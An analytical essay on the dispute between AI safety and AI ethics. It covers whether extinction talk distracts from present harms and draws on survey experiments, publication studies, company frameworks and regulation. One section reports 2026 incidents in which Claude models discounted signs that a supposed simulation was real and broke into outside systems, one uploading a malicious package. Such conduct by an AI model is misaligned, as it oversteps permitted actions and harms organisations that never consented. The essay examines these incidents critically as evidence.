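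Attention looks most like a fixed pool in regulation, because a legislature or a summit has only so many hours. Whittaker's complaint was mainly about regulation. She said people were using the ghost story to "hijack attention" from the problem that rules needed to solve. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how this could serve companies. An executive who warns of extinction advertises how powerful the product is, and can call for rules on future machines while avoiding rules on copyright, privacy and pay. Burdensome rules might also keep smaller competitors out.

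Companies can benefit from talk of extinction, but that does not prove a motive. Dismissing the risk can also benefit them, and executives used the distraction argument too. In November 2023, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges.

The two sets of risks don't always need separate rules, either. Bristow and colleagues, who call the division into two camps a false binary, find that people on both sides support many of the same policies. Organisations also plan for frequent small losses and rare ruinous ones together. Hospitals, for example, control infections every day and still rehearse for a fire. Governments therefore don't have to choose one subject, though they might still choose badly when time is short. Some critics would refuse to compare the risks at all, because they think the comparison lends respectability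 to an idea that serves the powerful.

### TESCREAL and Hinton's missing words

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also make a charge about motives, which does not depend on attention being limited. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements share hopes of a radically improved humanity, and Gebru and Torres link them to eugenics. As Häggström recounts Torres's view, people in AI safety and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible come from the same movements, so even those who now want to slow down would join the race once they thought the alignment problem was solved.

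Häggström finds some support for this in the behaviour of the leading companies, whose heads signed the extinction statement and kept racing. He rejects the rest as "grievance archaeology". Bristow and colleagues take a middle course, using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a particular conception of it. People can want AI to be safe without believing that superintelligence is humanity's destiny. An idea's origin may be a reason to examine it closely, but it can't settle whether a machine could escape human control. Bristow and colleagues say that Gebru and Torres themselves acknowledge uncertainty about how far AI developers hold these beliefs.

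Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Häggström says they cut the end of the sentence, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

The cut changes part of the meaning. Hinton did rank the two dangers, and a reader who objects to the ranking will object to the full sentence too. But the short version makes him an example of the distraction that critics feared, because it suggests he thought discrimination could wait. He had said the opposite, and he wanted action on both dangers.

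### Who tells whom to step back

Häggström expected to find people in each field telling the other to make way, but he concluded that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He did not count them, and he places his own work mostly in AI safety, so his impression needs checking against examples of such calls from AI safety.

Bristow and colleagues report that people in AI safety had dismissed the concerns of AI ethics as "pet issues" or as a fight over status, and that some had gloated about the media attention their own ideas received. Readers can't check all of these cases, because Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals. Yudkowsky's remark about "ethical" discussion as a distraction is another example.

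Most of these are insults or rankings, though, and few ask the other field to stop talking, so Häggström seems to be right in that narrow sense. The difference may come from the two sides' beliefs and circumstances rather than their manners. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is imaginary has a reason to want less talk of it, while someone who fears extinction can easily grant that bias is real. AI safety was also getting the headlines in 2023, so its supporters had less to complain about. Some of the complaints about extinction talk came from outside both fields, including from Clegg and from Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, who called it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction.

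### Testing for displacement

The best direct evidence concerns public attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

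Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines affected these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values for the number of hypotheses. A p-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce such a result, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

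| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

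Only the −0.42 result fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third study did not reproduce it, despite having 4,800 participants to the earlier study's 3,000. The existential headlines did make participants more worried about existential harm, so they were evidently paying attention to the headlines. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Häggström reports an earlier experiment, by Friedrich (2023), in which reading about AI safety increased support for addressing AI ethics problems.

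A survey is a weak test of distraction, however, because asking participants to rate the danger of bias reminds them of it. A newspaper reader may get no such reminder. Reading five headlines also differs from following months of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes's claim was more cautious than the paper's title. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals that does not settle whether funding and regulation are affected.

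There is little sign that funding for work on present harms was displaced in 2023. The Ford Foundation had granted the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, $570,000 over five years in 2021, and in August 2023 it granted $1.33 million over three. The foundation's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations may take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money could reflect priorities set before the letters.

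Google searches for eight of ten prominent researchers and organisations in AI ethics were also more common after existential risk reached the news in spring 2023 than in the months before. Häggström thinks indicators like this point to a substantial net gain for AI ethics that year, but warns that they can't establish a cause. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally, and nobody knows how much more AI ethics would have gained without the talk of extinction.

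Regulators' record was more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". A few days later Britain held its AI Safety Summit, where three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers replied that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. That may be true, but most of what AI ethics studies still got only one session.

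Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which fears make people act. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to press for rules on AI. The team showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from eighteen, and asked which was most and which least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last.

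If talk of extinction moves so few people, it is unlikely to have held the public's attention, though it could still have held officials' attention. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions largely decide policy when the public cares little about an issue. Their result is also less favourable to AI ethics than it first appears, because messages about inequality, a long-standing concern of the field, scored poorly too. The method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme had to come last however persuasive it was.

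Because they take the risk of extinction seriously, Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with present harms. Outrage over a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help prevent catastrophes. They concede that the outrage might instead produce only age limits on chatbots.

### Forecasts or values

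More evidence about displacement would not end the dispute if people disagree about what matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of disagreement in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and to find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. They then separated the basic disagreements from those that would disappear once the basic ones were resolved.

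On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. On jobs, 48% of the basic disagreements concerned forecasts. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

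These figures compare optimists with pessimists, not AI safety with AI ethics, and a podcast that favours scientific and technical talk may bring out fewer clashes of values. The method also considers risks one at a time, whereas the distraction argument is about choosing between them. Bristow and colleagues think values do divide the two fields, because AI safety tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

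But they also identify different estimates of the chance of losing control of AI as a root of the dispute, leading to disagreements about urgency, funding and even good faith. Someone who puts that chance near zero would divide the same budget differently from someone who puts it at one in ten, even if both cared about the same people.

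## How far apart the two fields stand, 2024 to 2026

Two recent studies of thousands of conference papers give a rough measure of the distance between the two fields, based on what researchers publish and with whom.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started from 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including FAccT and the largest ones on machine learning and language. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. They classified each author the same way, using the keywords in all of that author's papers.

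They report that 83.1% of co-authorships joined two people in the same field. The network covered only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 51% were mixed, 27% pure safety and 22% pure ethics. The 83.1% figure therefore depends on how the mixed authors were classified.

The published percentages imply that the calculation either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a field. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics authors had 68.2%. For every 100 links between the fields, there would then be 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Together, 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, stay within a field, which leaves no links to a separate mixed group.

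The two fields are still divided, since 83.1% of collaboration links stay within one field and only about half would if authors chose partners without regard to field. But this doesn't mean that four in five collaborations are between specialists. The 51% also doesn't mean that half of the authors work in both fields, because someone with nine papers on deceptive models and one that mentions fairness could count as mixed.

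Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and still on 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Only about five percentage points therefore reflect the division between the fields, because a few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their subject. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless took the 58.0% as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. The lengths of the chains are better evidence of distance, since only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. None of these figures measures how much the two sides read each other's work.

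### What each field publishes

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, also from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The biggest jump in their share was from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety papers passed them in 2025. At the seven mainstream conferences in the sample, which cover machine learning and language, ethics made up only 4.2% of papers that year.

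These numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro took their definition from AI companies' safety policies and the field's own research agendas. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, but leaves out most work on making ordinary systems reliable, which Roytburg and Miller had included. Of the papers in both studies that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27% as safety in their first screening. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

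The narrow definition probably exaggerates the growth, since few systems in 2020 were "highly capable" in the intended sense. It also makes the safety field look smaller. Over the six years, Silva and Oduro found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, while Roytburg and Miller, using a broader definition, found almost equal numbers in the two fields.

The table gives the share of each field's papers that had a given feature, according to the abstracts.

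| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Examines a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draws on systems in use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The coding rules account for some of the large gap in the first row. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and they did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people. An abstract about preventing human extinction could therefore be coded as not mentioning harm to people. The gaps in the lower rows are harder to attribute to the coding rules. Safety researchers mostly measure models, and very few study what happens to people who use a model or live with its decisions.

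Safety researchers also publish little at these conferences about the dangers their field is known for. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters concerned interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. The figure of 28 undercounts research on catastrophe, because some of this other work also aims to prevent it and the study excluded workshops, preprints and company reports. Still, if anything crowded out fairness research at these conferences, it was mostly work on making chatbots harder to misuse and easier to understand.

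### Did safety crowd out ethics?

Safety papers do not appear to have crowded out ethics papers. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, almost three times as many. Ethics papers rose almost fourfold, from 318 to 1,213. With that much growth, the conferences could accept more papers on red-teaming without rejecting papers on fairness.

The evidence from the mainstream conferences is less clear. Silva and Oduro say that ethics "fell" to 4.2% of papers there, but it can't have fallen from its 2020 level. The specialist ethics conferences published 138 papers in 2020. If nearly all of them counted as ethics, the mainstream conferences published about 180 of the year's 318 ethics papers, which was less than 3% of their total. The ethics share must therefore have peaked after 2020 and then declined. A decline while safety was growing fast is consistent with displacement,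 but ethics could equally have kept growing while other topics grew faster. The counts also can't measure how many doctoral students would have chosen fairness if safety had offered fewer jobs.

According to FAccT (2026), the conference received a record 985 full submissions, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325. It met in Montréal, where the first workshop took place in 2014. Evaluation was the largest of its six areas, with 115 papers, compared with 30 on law and policy. Evaluation is also a large part of AI safety, so the two fields now share a method even where they test for different things.

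### Whose harm counts

Silva and Oduro were more interested in whose suffering each field takes seriously than in which field was bigger. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. They argue that people in AI safety repeat this when they decide which harms are catastrophes and which are merely bias. They also cite the TESCREAL argument that the movement has roots in eugenics.

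They stated in advance which results would count against them, and none of those results appeared. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none of them named Black or African-diaspora communities. Across both fields, 254 papers focused on race, and only three of them described racial harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that together published 2.5% of all the papers.

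Some of this follows from the definition, which assigns social bias in language models to ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and rely instead on measures that don't use the label, such as each abstract's vocabulary. Those measures can't establish why the fields divide topics as they do. The definition also assigns most privacy research to ethics, regardless of whose privacy is affected. An ordinary division of labour could produce much the same counts as indifference to Black people. Ethics papers rarely named Black communities either; only 77, or 1.8%, did.

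The division of labour is a poor excuse, however, when a safety measure itself causes harm. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or the training that aligns a model, harmed speakers of African American English. Researchers still wrote about this as an ethics issue, though people who build a filter ought to know whose speech it blocks.

### Separate rules for separate harms

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they'll do if a model crosses a threshold. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's, where "unlawful discrimination at scale" leads to a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory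 outcomes in ordinary use.

A company could reply that discrimination law already covers biased hiring programs, while older laws were not written for models that help design pathogens. That justifies extra rules about pathogens, but not leaving discrimination out. A company could easily set a threshold for discrimination, such as a maximum gap in error rates between groups. *Gender Shades* measured such gaps in 2018.

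The British government drew a similar line in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This decision came about as close as any in these years to displacing concerns about bias outright. But the government also dropped the word "safety", so the change looks more like a turn towards national security than a victory for people worried about extinction.

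Two American states passed laws that addressed different fears about AI. Colorado's law of May 2024, as passed, required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It also gave people a right to an explanation and an appeal, much as the FAT/ML principles had recommended. Businesses objected, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026. The text is therefore better evidence of what Colorado's legislators feared in 2024 than of what employers have had to do since.

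California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to the state. The largest of them must also publish their plans for preventing catastrophe. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A program that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not qualify. California also regulates discrimination by automated hiring systems, through Civil Rights Council rules that took effect on 1 October 2025, two days after Newsom signed SB 53.

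### The incidents of 2026

A disclosure by Anthropic in the summer of 2026 made loss of control harder for critics to dismiss as hypothetical than it had been in 2023. In four cases, the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

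Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it had little obvious reason to make the behaviour look worse than it was. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also got into other companies' systems during tests.

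These incidents fit neither side of the old contrast between near-term and long-term risk. On the four scales that Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed, they involved unusually capable systems, but the effects were immediate, the facts fairly well established and the known damage limited. They resemble the cleaning robot that applied in an office what it had learned in a factory. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was first author of the paper that described that robot. The incidents also raise the familiar AI ethics question of who is accountable to the outside organisations, which never agreed to take part in a test.

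Gebru thinks that talk of models going rogue obscures who is responsible. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a *Wired* interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon. When a bridge falls, she said, people ask who built it so badly. Yudkowsky's earlier remark about bridges also put the burden on the builder. But the comparison doesn't hold for prevention, because engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, while nobody can yet calculate what a trained model will do when a supposed simulation turns out to be real. Anthropic can be fully responsible for the break-ins and still need to study why Claude kept going.

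The incidents support part of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. They show that a model can have the skill to enter real systems, that developers can fail to contain it, and that it can carry on despite signs that it should stop. Any account of how AI might escape human control needs all three. But the models were carrying out tasks that people had given them. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, and the incidents are not evidence that a model wanted to preserve itself or could have resisted people trying to shut it down. Extinction would require much more, including that people fail to recover from the first disasters. The incidents should change the minds of people who thought models would never do anything of the kind, but they are weaker evidence about whether such accidents could grow into a catastrophe.

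### The distraction argument returns

In early September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Elon Musk urged a slowdown in AI development, citing a risk to humanity's existence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

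Her argument is stronger than a guess about the executives' motives because it doesn't depend on whether they were sincere. But her own examples count against displacement, because those movements grew up during three years of headlines about extinction. The September warnings may have been meant to divert the movements, and may still do so, but the earlier warnings evidently didn't.

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said AI companies were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying for "self-policing" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. Two days earlier, on 29 September, President Trump and executives from several technology companies had signed a voluntary safety standard at the White House, according to 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), a Chinese interview with her.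 A voluntary standard is what one would expect if her account of the lobbying is right. It would also disappoint many people who fear extinction, and the pause letter she criticised in 2023 had also called for liability.

By 2026 the argument had spread well beyond two groups of researchers. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for American public radio, described a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. Its illustration showed Gebru, Amodei and Hinton alongside the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, Steve Bannon and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser.

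### One field or two

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* that AI safety should mean all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation would then belong to it as fully as work on loss of control. They recommend this definition, without claiming that everyone already uses it, because people would have to judge each project on its merits instead of by an arbitrary division between fields.

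Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of mostly peer-reviewed research. They found much safety work on practical problems with current systems. They warn that tying the field to extinction risk could put off researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt that risk against useful safeguards. Silva and Oduro's count of 28 papers supports Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's description of the literature, but not necessarily their remedy.

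Roytburg and Miller offer more practical proposals. They want joint conference sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. They suggest that auditors borrow interpretability methods from AI safety, and that safety researchers borrow ways of consulting the public when deciding which "human values" a model should follow. They also propose shared tests in which a model would have to resist misuse and treat groups fairly at the same time.

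Silva and Oduro warn against reading their findings as a case for absorbing research on race into AI safety on that field's existing terms. Merging the two fields under one name could make the combined field look broader while the same people still chose the tests and thresholds.

Suppose a safety filter wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary messages overall. A tenth of its users write in African American English, and it blocks 11% of their messages but only 1% of everyone else's. The kind of test that Roytburg and Miller propose would expose this disparity because it would compare the groups. A test that reported only the average would miss it, and a developer could still publish that average as a safety result.
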